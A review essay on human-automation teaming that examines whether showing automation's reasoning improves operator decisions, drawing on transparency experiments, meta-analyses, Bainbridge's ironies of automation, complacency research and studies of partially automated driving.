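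Current AI agents often work from files in which a team records its goals, plans and decisions. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that such files recreate the brigade commander's problem, where everyone has access to the information but nobody knows who has taken in what. The files can also go out of date, so an agent may keep pursuing a goal that the team dropped in a meeting but left in the file. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which context files made agents more expensive to run without generally improving their success. They also cite Shaikh and colleagues (2024), who found that language models did less than people to establish common ground, for instance by asking for clarification or acknowledging what the other person meant. The models seemed to respond as if common ground already existed.

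Lindley and colleagues suggest checking and rebuilding a team's understanding at moments when a mistake would have consequences. The proposal is reasonable but untested. They draw on two qualitative studies of teams and their own experience of working with agents, and they describe these cases as illustrations.

Combining results from this field is risky because "human-AI team" covers very different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers and found five distinct types of team. In one paper, a person and an AI used facial recognition to decide who could enter a building. In another, two people and an AI carried out aerial reconnaissance. A finding about shared mental models in the reconnaissance team might not apply to the team controlling entry to the building.

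### Is "teammate" the wrong word?

Tong traces the argument over what to call such machines back to the 1960s. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider imagined thinking with a computer as one does with a colleague, and in 1962 Douglas Engelbart described computers as a means of extending human abilities. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman sides with Engelbart and wants designers to build "supertools". One model is the digital camera, which automates much of the work, such as measuring light and steadying the image, but leaves the photographer in control of the picture.

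According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute, Shneiderman thinks the word "teammate" leads designers to imitate people instead of exploiting what computers do differently. Critics also fear that the word obscures human responsibility. Some designers and developers who use language models share this worry. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a user researcher said that once a model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". But participants in the same study found it useful to treat a model as a partner in brainstorming, where the results were provisional and a person clearly made the final judgement.

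The word can also encourage false expectations. An employee told to make 10,000 copies of a document with a blank first page would probably ask whether the blank page was intended, and someone who thinks of a machine as a colleague may assume that it would ask too. Some of the best support for this objection comes from Klein and colleagues, who point out that people often predict what their teammates will do from how they themselves think, and that this usually fails with machines. They also said that no automation then existing or foreseeable could fully enter into the kind of compact that people make. They thought future agents might at most be teammates in the way that a young child or a novice can be.

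Defenders of the metaphor reply that teammates need not be equals. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) argues that an AI teammate need not have the same capability, responsibility or authority as the people, and should not take control from them. Other researchers complain that those who prefer "tool" pick examples that are too simple, such as a camera, which doesn't carry out its own plan while the photographer does something else.

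Most of the requirements apply whether or not people think of the automation as a team member. The pilots of flight 3272 needed to know that their autopilot was running out of control authority, whether they saw it as a crew member or as equipment. An engineer can test whether a display would have shown them this in time, and whether they could have corrected the turn without taking over everything at once. Shneiderman, who argues for combining high automation with high human control, asks for much the same things.

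The agreement to cooperate is harder to apply to machines. Designers can make a machine announce that it is about to stop, which is one requirement of the Basic Compact. But a machine cannot be held to account for breaking the agreement, as a colleague can. If an autopilot disconnects without warning, the people who designed, approved and operated it are responsible.

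## Does showing the machine's reasoning improve decisions?

An operator who can see how a machine arrived at its advice should be better at telling good advice from bad. This prediction matters most to those who want operators to know the mechanism, but it also matters to Lee and See, who want designers to show intermediate results, and to those who want machines to be team players that reveal their intentions. The prediction is fairly easy to test. Researchers give people an aid that is sometimes wrong, vary how much of its reasoning they see, and count how often they accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

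### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

In one of the best-known tests, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe their earlier experiments with this task in *A Framework of Automation Use*. They showed about 200 slides, half of them with a soldier, for about three quarters of a second each. The aid was a "contrast detector", a program that supposedly scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

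In those experiments, students relied on the aid too much or too little depending on when they saw its answer. When the aid answered first, their error rate was 27 per cent where the aid was wrong and 13 per cent where it was right, so relying on it too much was the larger problem. In other experiments, students answered before seeing the aid's answer. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count on ten random slides, with cafeteria coupons as the reward for correct answers. Even among students who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81 per cent chose their own answers.

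Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three more studies with the soldier task in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve their trust.

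A program that looks for contrasts might mistake a shadow for a person. A student who knows this can excuse an error that would otherwise look stupid. But the slide has already gone, so the student can't check it for shadows, and the explanation gives hardly any help in deciding which answers to reject. It raises trust in general without improving what Lee and See call resolution. The added trust reduces disuse of a good aid but leads to misuse of a poor one.

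A general explanation can still improve results if people would otherwise follow a good aid too little. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had participants steer ships clear of collisions in a simplified task, with help from an imperfect aid. In one experiment, they told some participants beforehand which features of the situation the aid took into account. These participants followed the aid more and performed better. Following an aid more improves performance whenever the aid is better than the person, so the result doesn't show that they had learned to spot its bad advice.

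### Three levels of transparency

Most later experiments display the reasons for each piece of advice as it appears, so that people can check it. Many follow Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) traces the model partly to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and partly to Lee and See's account of trust as based on purpose, process and performance. The model sorts the information a display can give the operator into the machine's goals and proposed actions (Level 1), the reasons for them (Level 2), and the outcomes the machine projects, with their uncertainty (Level 3).

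Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of experiments based on this model, nearly all with the same task. A participant sends one of two uninhabited land, sea or air vehicles to search an area. The better choice depends on how long each vehicle takes, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it uses. Each mission gives these three factors different weights, such as 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Bad weather and other hazards on a vehicle's path change its scores, and a map shows by how much. An aid called the Recommender names one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B, and the participant chooses between them.

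| Level | What the display adds | Example from the vehicle task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and proposed action | The aid recommends the ground vehicle, and the row for travel time is the largest in a table because time counts most |
| 2 | Reasons | The table marks the ground vehicle "better" on time and "poorer" on fuel, and a symbol shows that the aid has counted a thunderstorm on the other vehicle's path |
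| 3 | Projected outcomes | A bar shows the thunderstorm adding 14 minutes to the other vehicle's journey, and the total time that results |

The Recommender errs either by leaving out a hazard or by getting the size of its effect wrong. For example, the map might show that a thunderstorm adds 14 minutes when the Recommender adds only 10. A participant with a Level 1 display sees only the advice and has to work out both vehicles' scores to check it. A participant with the full display can compare the "10" on the bar with the "14" on the map. If the Recommender has left out the storm, the storm's symbol is missing from the bar. The full display makes checking much easier, but participants still have to compare the bar with the map themselves.

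The task suits transparency unusually well. All the facts are on the screen, participants know what sort of mistakes to expect, and the display shows the step at which the aid went wrong. Some missions contain a mistake that doesn't change which vehicle is better, so participants can't simply reject the advice whenever they find a mistake.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each, half with a low-transparency display (roughly Level 1) and half with a high-transparency one (all three levels). The aid was right 75 per cent of the time. With the high-transparency display, students accepted more of the right advice, decided about a second faster and rated their workload slightly lower, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

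*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared two fuller displays. Both showed the aid's final score for each vehicle on each capability, but only one showed which hazards the aid had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for them. Some of the 193 participants had an aid that was right 65 per cent of the time, and others had one that was right 90 per cent of the time. Participants also had to judge whether the aid's information was accurate, and accepting right advice counted as correct only if they also judged the information correctly.

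In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two more experiments with low- and high-transparency displays and an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. Each arrow in the table runs from the less to the more transparent display.

| Participants | Aid is right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | 75% | 86% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
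| 193 | 65% or 90% | 88% → 94% | No significant difference |
| 73 | 80% | 88% → 92% | No significant difference |
| 88 | 80% | Significantly higher with the fuller display | No significant difference |

The same pattern appears in all four rows. Showing the reasoning reduced disuse but left misuse where it was.

The reduction in disuse is worth having. In the first experiment, 100 missions contained 75 pieces of right advice and 25 of wrong advice. With the low-transparency display, students therefore made about 82 or 83 correct choices, and with the full display about 86 or 87. In 20 practice missions without the aid they had been right about 83 per cent of the time, and following the aid blindly would have given 75. The aid did little for them until they could see its reasoning. (The comparison is rough, since the practice missions came first and there were few of them.)

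Gegoff and colleagues found the clearest benefit with the less reliable aid. With the more limited display, people using this aid made poorer use of correct advice than people using the 90 per cent reliable aid. With the fuller display, this difference disappeared. Seeing the calculation apparently let people accept correct advice from an aid they had reason to doubt. People with the fuller display rated the aid as more usable but did not trust it more.

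Even with the full display, people rejected only 65 per cent of the wrong advice from the more reliable aid, compared with 76 per cent of the wrong advice from the less reliable one. People with the more limited display rejected about as much of the more reliable aid's wrong advice, at 67 per cent. The figures for the more reliable aid rest on few cases, because this aid, which was 90 per cent reliable, gave inaccurate information on only 12 of the 120 missions, and on some of those its advice was still right.

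### Why the two rates move differently

Researchers often combine the two rates into one score for sensitivity, meaning how well people distinguish right advice from wrong. A second score, for bias, measures how inclined they are to agree whatever the advice. If *H* is the share of right advice that people accept and *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept, then:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

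bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A negative *c* means a tendency to agree.

In the experiment with 131 students, *H* rose from 86 to 91 per cent, while *F* went from 28 to 27 per cent. On these averages, sensitivity rises from 1.66 to 1.95, and bias moves from −0.25 to −0.36. (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft calculated the scores for each student and then averaged them, which gives a similar rise in sensitivity, from 1.81 to 2.15.) The students got better at telling right advice from wrong, but they also became readier to agree. Both changes raised *H*, but their effects on *F* were opposite and almost cancelled out.

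If sensitivity had risen while bias stayed at −0.25, students would have accepted 89 per cent of right advice and rejected 77 per cent of wrong advice. They would have made about 86 correct choices in 100, almost the same total as before. Which result is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. For a film recommendation, the extra agreement does no harm. If accepting a bad plan could kill someone while rejecting a good one only wastes fuel, rejecting 77 per cent of wrong advice would be much more valuable.

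A paper can therefore report that transparency "improves accuracy" even when people accept just as many of the machine's errors. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a worse result from a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, also on uninhabited vehicles. Greater transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice and lowered their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

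### Confidence, risk and time

Those who start from trust would instead give priority to showing how likely the advice is to be right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this too. About half of their students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" in each piece of advice, having learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. The labels were accurate, but students who saw them did no better overall than those who didn't.

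The students took longer over advice labelled somewhat confident, and rejected 74 per cent of it when it was wrong, compared with 64 per cent of wrong advice labelled highly confident. But they also rejected more of the right advice. This experiment left little room for the labels to help. If the students had accepted all the highly confident advice and worked out the other missions alone, as well as they had in practice, they would have made about 86 correct choices in 100. They actually made about 85.

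Confidence information should help more when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid that advised them on dealing with ice on the aircraft. Its advice was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and 25 per cent of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many did the opposite of what the aid advised when its confidence was low, which made sense because that advice was usually wrong, but would be a bad policy if it were right 60 per cent of the time.

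Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied how much money participants could lose by choosing the wrong vehicle. Participants could pay to check the aid's advice with a calculator. When more money was at stake, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. Greater transparency made them check less often and did not make their decisions more accurate.

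Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit because people reached equally good decisions with less effort. That is reasonable if people used the display in place of the calculator, but less reassuring if they saw some reasoning and assumed that somebody had already done the checking. The accuracy figures are consistent with either explanation.

Time pressure had the opposite effect to high stakes. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With less time, participants used the aid less accurately and found the work harder. Greater transparency improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from time pressure. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust did not match the aid's reliability were told to take their time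 and check the display, but this did not make their use of the aid more accurate.

### Letting people ask for the reasoning

People might pay more attention to reasons they have asked for, but being able to choose how much of the aid's reasoning to see did not improve participants' use of it in either experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues. In each experiment, participants spent one block of 50 missions choosing between low and high transparency. High transparency carried no penalty, but they chose it on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. Across the two, 33 of the 161 participants never chose it. In the first experiment, participants chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but no more often when an error would cost them a larger part of their bonus.

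These were also the two experiments in which the fuller display did not significantly improve sensitivity, even when participants had no choice of display. The first mixed the two displays at random and let people study each mission before the advice appeared, which may have weakened the effect. The second returned to the group's usual method, and its result was closer to those of the earlier experiments.

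Practice also seems to matter. In the second experiment, people who used the full display in their first block did no better than people who started with the low-transparency one. But in the last block, people using the full display had higher sensitivity than those using the low-transparency one. Two and a half hours may be too short to learn to use such a display, so short experiments may underestimate how much it could help people who use it every day.

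Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments, including these two. On average, high transparency increased sensitivity, trust, usability ratings and acceptance of correct advice, and reduced workload and decision time. It did not increase rejection of wrong advice.

It is not clear why participants accepted the wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the reasoning when the aid was usually right, but they did not track eye movements, so participants may have looked at the reasoning and misread it. Better displays could reduce misreading, but they might do little for people who have stopped looking.

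### Tests with professionals

Students choosing vehicles one at a time face a very different task from operators in a control room. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft list several studies of experts in realistic simulations, including one of nuclear plant control by Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson and one of ship navigation by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues. They conclude that these studies generally support transparency.

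The nuclear research is less favourable than this suggests. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, cites Skraaning and Jamieson's work as an example of conflicting results. As the automation became more capable, operators who received more information about it had well-calibrated trust but performed worst.

The scale of the automation may explain some of this. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, transparency is easy to apply to a single component, but across a whole work system it can change people's roles, how they divide tasks and how they work together. A pump controller that displays its target flow does not change the operator's job, but automation that runs a long procedure and reports each step may leave the operator only watching. Experts in such settings also often supervise a process rather than judge separate pieces of advice,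 so "accuracy" means something different from what it means in the vehicle task.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also count the ship navigation study among the favourable ones, but they take it as a warning to be careful with transparency where decisions are urgent. An officer with two minutes to avoid a collision has to read the machine's reasons in that time while also keeping a lookout.

The least favourable result comes from a US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-four Army aviators carried out several tasks at once on a computer while a controller estimated their workload and offered to take over a task when the workload grew too high. The display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions in only some sessions. The researchers separately varied whether the aviators could choose to hand over a task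 or the controller took it without asking.

Showing the automation's state and rationale increased the aviators' workload (p = 0.002) and made them less efficient at handling several tasks. With the opaque display, they understood the situation better and were better at projecting what would happen next (p = 0.005). The transparent display did not significantly raise their trust (p = 0.098), but being able to decide on the handover did. Having that decision also helped them keep track of the situation when control changed hands. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with the reasoning available on request or in selected phases of flight.

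The aviators benefited from being able to direct the automation but not from being able to observe more of it, which supports one half of the view that automation should behave like a team member and counts against the other. However, the sample was small, and the tasks were a laboratory substitute for flying. The automation also took over tasks rather than making recommendations, so there was no wrong advice for the display to expose. A display designed to reveal errors therefore had no chance to make up for the attention it required.

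Comparing the aviators with the students suggests when a fuller display is likely to help. In the vehicle task, the bars saved students from doing sums themselves, and the students had nothing else to attend to. The aviators were already dividing their attention among several tasks, and the rationale gave them more to read. Gegoff and colleagues also note that their displays used icons and bars, while many earlier experiments had used text. Showing the reasoning can therefore reduce or increase an operator's work, depending on what it replaces and how the designer presents it.

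### Why the reviews disagree

Early evidence was mixed. Bhaskara found five studies comparing levels of transparency. Performance generally improved when people saw an agent's reasoning, but in some studies it got worse again when they saw still more information. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed a larger group of studies from safety-critical fields. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite it in support of transparency, along with a statistical review, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). They read the two reviews as showing that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without increasing time or workload.

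Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* was more cautious. It pooled ten studies and found no grounds for concluding that transparency improves task performance on average, in those studies and others like them. The two meta-analyses differ in which studies they include, what they measure and what they count as transparency.

Sargent and colleagues drew on 81 studies. Rajabiyazdi included only randomised controlled trials in which people faced some uncertainty and had something to lose, and which made one of several comparisons defined in advance. Forty-six experiments qualified and 30 of them measured task performance, but the analysis covers only ten of those 30. Some studies had not reported their results in a form Rajabiyazdi could use.

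The number of studies alone could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that transparency helps by 0.3 standard deviations on average, between a small and a moderate effect, and that the effect varies from system to system with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose each study measures its own effect with a standard error of 0.3. If ten such studies average 0.3, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.66. It includes zero, so a careful analyst can't conclude that transparency helps. With 81 studies and the same average, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.43, so the analyst reports a benefit, although the true average effect is the same in both cases.

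A review can therefore fail to establish that transparency helps without showing that it doesn't. But the larger review should not reassure designers much either. In this example, even with 81 studies, the effect in a new system could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 1.3, or from substantial harm to a very large benefit. Adding studies makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make individual systems more alike. This fits Rajabiyazdi's broader conclusion in the 2023 talk that there is little evidence for transparency as a general design principle.

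The findings also depend on which outcomes are measured. The ten-study analysis covers only task performance, whereas Sargent and colleagues also looked at trust, workload and situation awareness. The soldier experiments show that a rise in trust is not a benefit in itself. Task performance also combines different measures, and a reviewer's choice among them can change the conclusion. In the experiments on uninhabited vehicles, transparency improved overall accuracy but showed no effect on the rejection of wrong advice.

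The kind of information shown may matter most, but it is the hardest to assess. Rajabiyazdi separates studies that add one type of information to a display from those that add two or more, and criticises Sargent and colleagues for not specifying a basis for comparing their studies. Many of the vehicle experiments add reasons and projected outcomes together, so they would belong in the second group. But Rajabiyazdi's own categories are based only on how many types a study adds. A study that adds the machine's current state and one that adds its reasons would both count as adding one type, so a designer couldn't use an average over such studies to decide which type to add.

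The ten studies also cannot show whether experts and novices respond differently, because eight of them fall into just one of Rajabiyazdi's three skill categories. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. If such studies are missing, the true average effect is probably smaller than the published one. Tatasciore and colleagues gave this bias as a reason for publishing their two disappointing experiments and including them in their pooled analysis. Rajabiyazdi has also reported an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with a machine-learning aid. Seeing the aid's rationale did not detectably improve their reliance, trust, performance or workload.

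## Does understanding keep operators attentive?

Participants in most of the display experiments had to accept or reject every piece of advice, so they had a reason to look at each one. An officer supervising a ship's navigation system may go hours without having to make a decision, and a driver whose car steers itself along a motorway may go the whole journey without making one. They have to choose when to look at the machine, as well as interpret what they see.

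Teaching operators how the automation works should help if they miss failures because they don't understand it. But if they have stopped looking, better knowledge will help only if it changes when or where they look.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that the designers could not automate, and must also watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. But automation takes away most of what operators need to monitor it and take over.

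Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while novices make it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may control the plant like a novice. They then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own clumsy corrections. A plant that needs a human to take over probably has something wrong with it, so the operator needs more skill than usual at a time when their skill has faded.

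Taking over also requires knowledge. Like those who want operators to know the mechanism, Bainbridge held that people can invent a strategy for an unusual situation only if they have adequate knowledge of the process. But people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens. They will probably understand and remember little from classroom lessons without practical exercises. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

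An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They built up predictions and decisions about it, which were more useful than a list of readings. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation has had no time to build these up.

To show why monitoring automation is difficult, Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950. They suggest that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on research in psychology and neuroscience, argues that perfect vigilance is impossible. Making operators write readings in a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing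 what they are. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

Even an operator who never looked away would have trouble checking the computer's decisions. A computer can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator can't repeat its calculations in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. That judgement is a poor check if the plant uses a computer because people weren't good enough at making these decisions.

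Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment, and its argument is strongest for systems that rarely fail. Operators who handle alarms all day get plenty of practice controlling the plant and thinking about it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

### Missing failures that people can recognise

Investigators long used complacency, or checking automation too little because it is usually right, to explain accidents. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch any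 malfunctions the routine missed.

For some participants, the routine detected a constant percentage of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than the others. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

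The efficient monitoring suggests that people could recognise a malfunction, so teaching them how the routine worked would probably not have helped. With two other tasks to do, they gave the monitoring too little attention to catch what the routine missed.

The result also complicates the usual idea of complacency, because some people in the constant group used a routine with low reliability. Changes in reliability may themselves have kept the other participants watching. But a designer could hardly make a good machine worse for part of the day to get the same effect. Bainbridge had already warned that adding artificial failures would make operators distrust the machine.

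Complacency is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. This bias can cause errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice. For example, a nurse might overlook a patient's decline because no alarm sounded, or give an unnecessary drug because a computer recommended it.

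According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. These findings suggest that a better manual would not be enough to fix the problem. The review gives attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias.

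Changing the work itself worked better. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a similar simulation, in which people monitored an automated engine-status task during three 30-minute sessions. All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had monitored poorly did so. After the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more of its failures.

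Ten minutes of manual work probably taught people little about how the automation worked. It may have reminded them how often engine faults occurred, or got them back into the habit of looking at that part of the screen. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model that reproduces the main findings, including the effects of constant reliability and of returning control to the operator from time to time. The model is a network of simple connected units, loosely inspired by the brain. Its results suggest that complacency need not involve a deliberate decision to stop checking or a false belief about the machine, but they do not prove that people work the same way.

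### The out-of-the-loop problem

An operator who notices a failure still has to deal with it. Endsley and Kiris studied this in 1995 by giving people a navigation task and an expert system to help them, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Participants who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people had gone from working out the answer themselves to passively receiving it.

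Knowing the expert system's rules better might not have helped much with this. A driver who always follows a navigation app may know how it chooses routes and still not know which road the car is on. If the app fails, the driver needs to know where they are and which way they were heading, and they would have known both if they had been choosing the turns themselves.

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on what happens as automation takes over more of a task. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, describes their result as a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people have poorer situation awareness and recover less well when the automation fails. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. A person who receives only an analysis still has to think about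 the situation to decide. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails and how bad a failure would be.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This supports the concern about operators losing awareness, but raising awareness would not necessarily improve performance by the same amount, since skilled people may be better at both. Of the seven factors the analysis linked to situation awareness, task type had the strongest association. Changing operators' tasks may therefore be at least as promising as improving their knowledge.

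### When is it worth checking?

Calling operators complacent implies that they should have checked more. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure doesn't prove they should have. An operator with several tasks can't look at everything all the time, so they will miss some failures even when they divide their attention as well as possible. In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki argued that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor design.

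In the simplest case, where a check always reveals a failure and allows the operator to prevent its harm, a check is worthwhile if:

chance of failure × cost of missing a failure > cost of checking

Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 cases on average, and missing a failure is as bad as having to do 500 checks. Checking all 1,000 cases to catch one failure is then not worthwhile. If missing a failure is as bad as having to do 5,000 checks, checking them all is worthwhile. The machine is equally reliable in both situations, but never checking it is sensible in the first and reckless in the second.

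Knowing when the machine fails can change when an operator should check it. Suppose that it handles 100,000 cases and fails in 100 of them, and that 90 of those failures occur in 2,000 cases with heavy rain, which the operator can recognise. The chance of failure in heavy rain is then 4.5 per cent. At the lower cost of failure, the average loss from skipping a check is 22.5 units in heavy rain and about 0.05 units in the other 98,000 cases. Even at the higher cost of failure, the average loss in those other cases is only about 0.5 units, so the operator should check only in heavy rain.

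| Cases the operator checks | Total cost if a missed failure costs 500 | Total cost if a missed failure costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| All 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2,000 picked at random | 51,000 | 492,000 |
| The 2,000 in heavy rain | 7,000 | 52,000 |

An operator who knows about the rain does far better than one who checks just as often at random and, at either cost, better than one who checks everything. So understanding can improve monitoring without making anyone more attentive overall.

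The same knowledge leads the operator to ignore the other 98,000 cases and miss the ten failures among them. If the machine develops a new fault that appears in dry weather, this operator will be slow to notice it. An operator who has no theory about the failures and checks at random would have a small chance of finding it.

The calculation also assumes that an operator who checks will see the failure. If a check catches only half the failures, checking in heavy rain costs 29,500 units instead of 7,000, at the lower cost of failure. This is still better than not checking, but most of the cost comes from failures the operator missed despite checking. Operators may also skip worthwhile checks, because the effort falls on them while much of the harm from a missed failure may fall on passengers or patients.

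To judge whether people check automation too little, researchers need to know the best way to divide attention in a particular task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates this for a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as the complacency explanation would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which fits that explanation badly, because growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

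### Drivers who look away

People with no professional training in monitoring automation now have to do it in partly automated cars. The car steers and controls its speed in some conditions, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partly automated driving with manual driving.

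Drivers looked away from the road about half a standard deviation more when the automation was on. The effect remained when Vasta and Biondi left out glances at the instrument panel, so drivers were not just checking on the system. Mental workload did not differ on average, so supervising the car was apparently no easier than driving it.

Drivers also did more unrelated things, such as using a phone, but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from only eight studies and shows signs of publication bias. The effect was large in simulators, at about 0.76 standard deviations, but only 0.11 and not statistically significant on real roads. Only one study let drivers choose when to use the automation, and they did fewer unrelated things when they had that choice than when the researchers told them which mode to use.

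Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers get bored and look for something to do. Another explanation comes from the calculation about checking. A driver who has seen the car stay in its lane for months has good reason to expect it to do so for the next few seconds. Looking away is still unsafe, because someone can die if the driver is wrong. However, the studies measured where drivers looked and what they did, not how often they crashed.

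In two of the studies, only drivers who had used such systems before did more unrelated things with the automation on. This counts against the idea that understanding keeps people attentive, since these drivers presumably knew more about how the car behaved. But much of what they had learned was that it usually behaved well, and Vasta and Biondi think they may have trusted it too much. Overtrust would be worse on difficult roads, because trust built up on easy ones would fall only slowly.

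Knowing a system's limits is different from having seen it succeed. A driver who knows that the car may not brake for stationary vehicles has a reason to look up when traffic ahead slows. Vasta and Biondi sensibly recommend teaching drivers about such limits, but they excluded studies that tested training programmes, so their analysis can't show whether such teaching works.

### What transparency can repair

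Transparency can make checking easier. In the earlier example, where a missed failure means a loss of 500 units, checking all 100,000 cases takes 100,000 units of effort and is not worthwhile. If a better display cuts the effort of each check from 1 unit to 0.1, checking them all takes 10,000 units, compared with a loss of 50,000 from never checking. The bars in the uninhabited-vehicle experiments similarly saved people from doing sums. A display can also show operators which cases are risky, so that they know where to look.

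It can also expose a growing fault that the automation is masking, as the autopilot masked one on Comair flight 3272. Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously because gradual decline is hard to notice, whereas people often praise machines and workers that get worse gradually instead of stopping suddenly.

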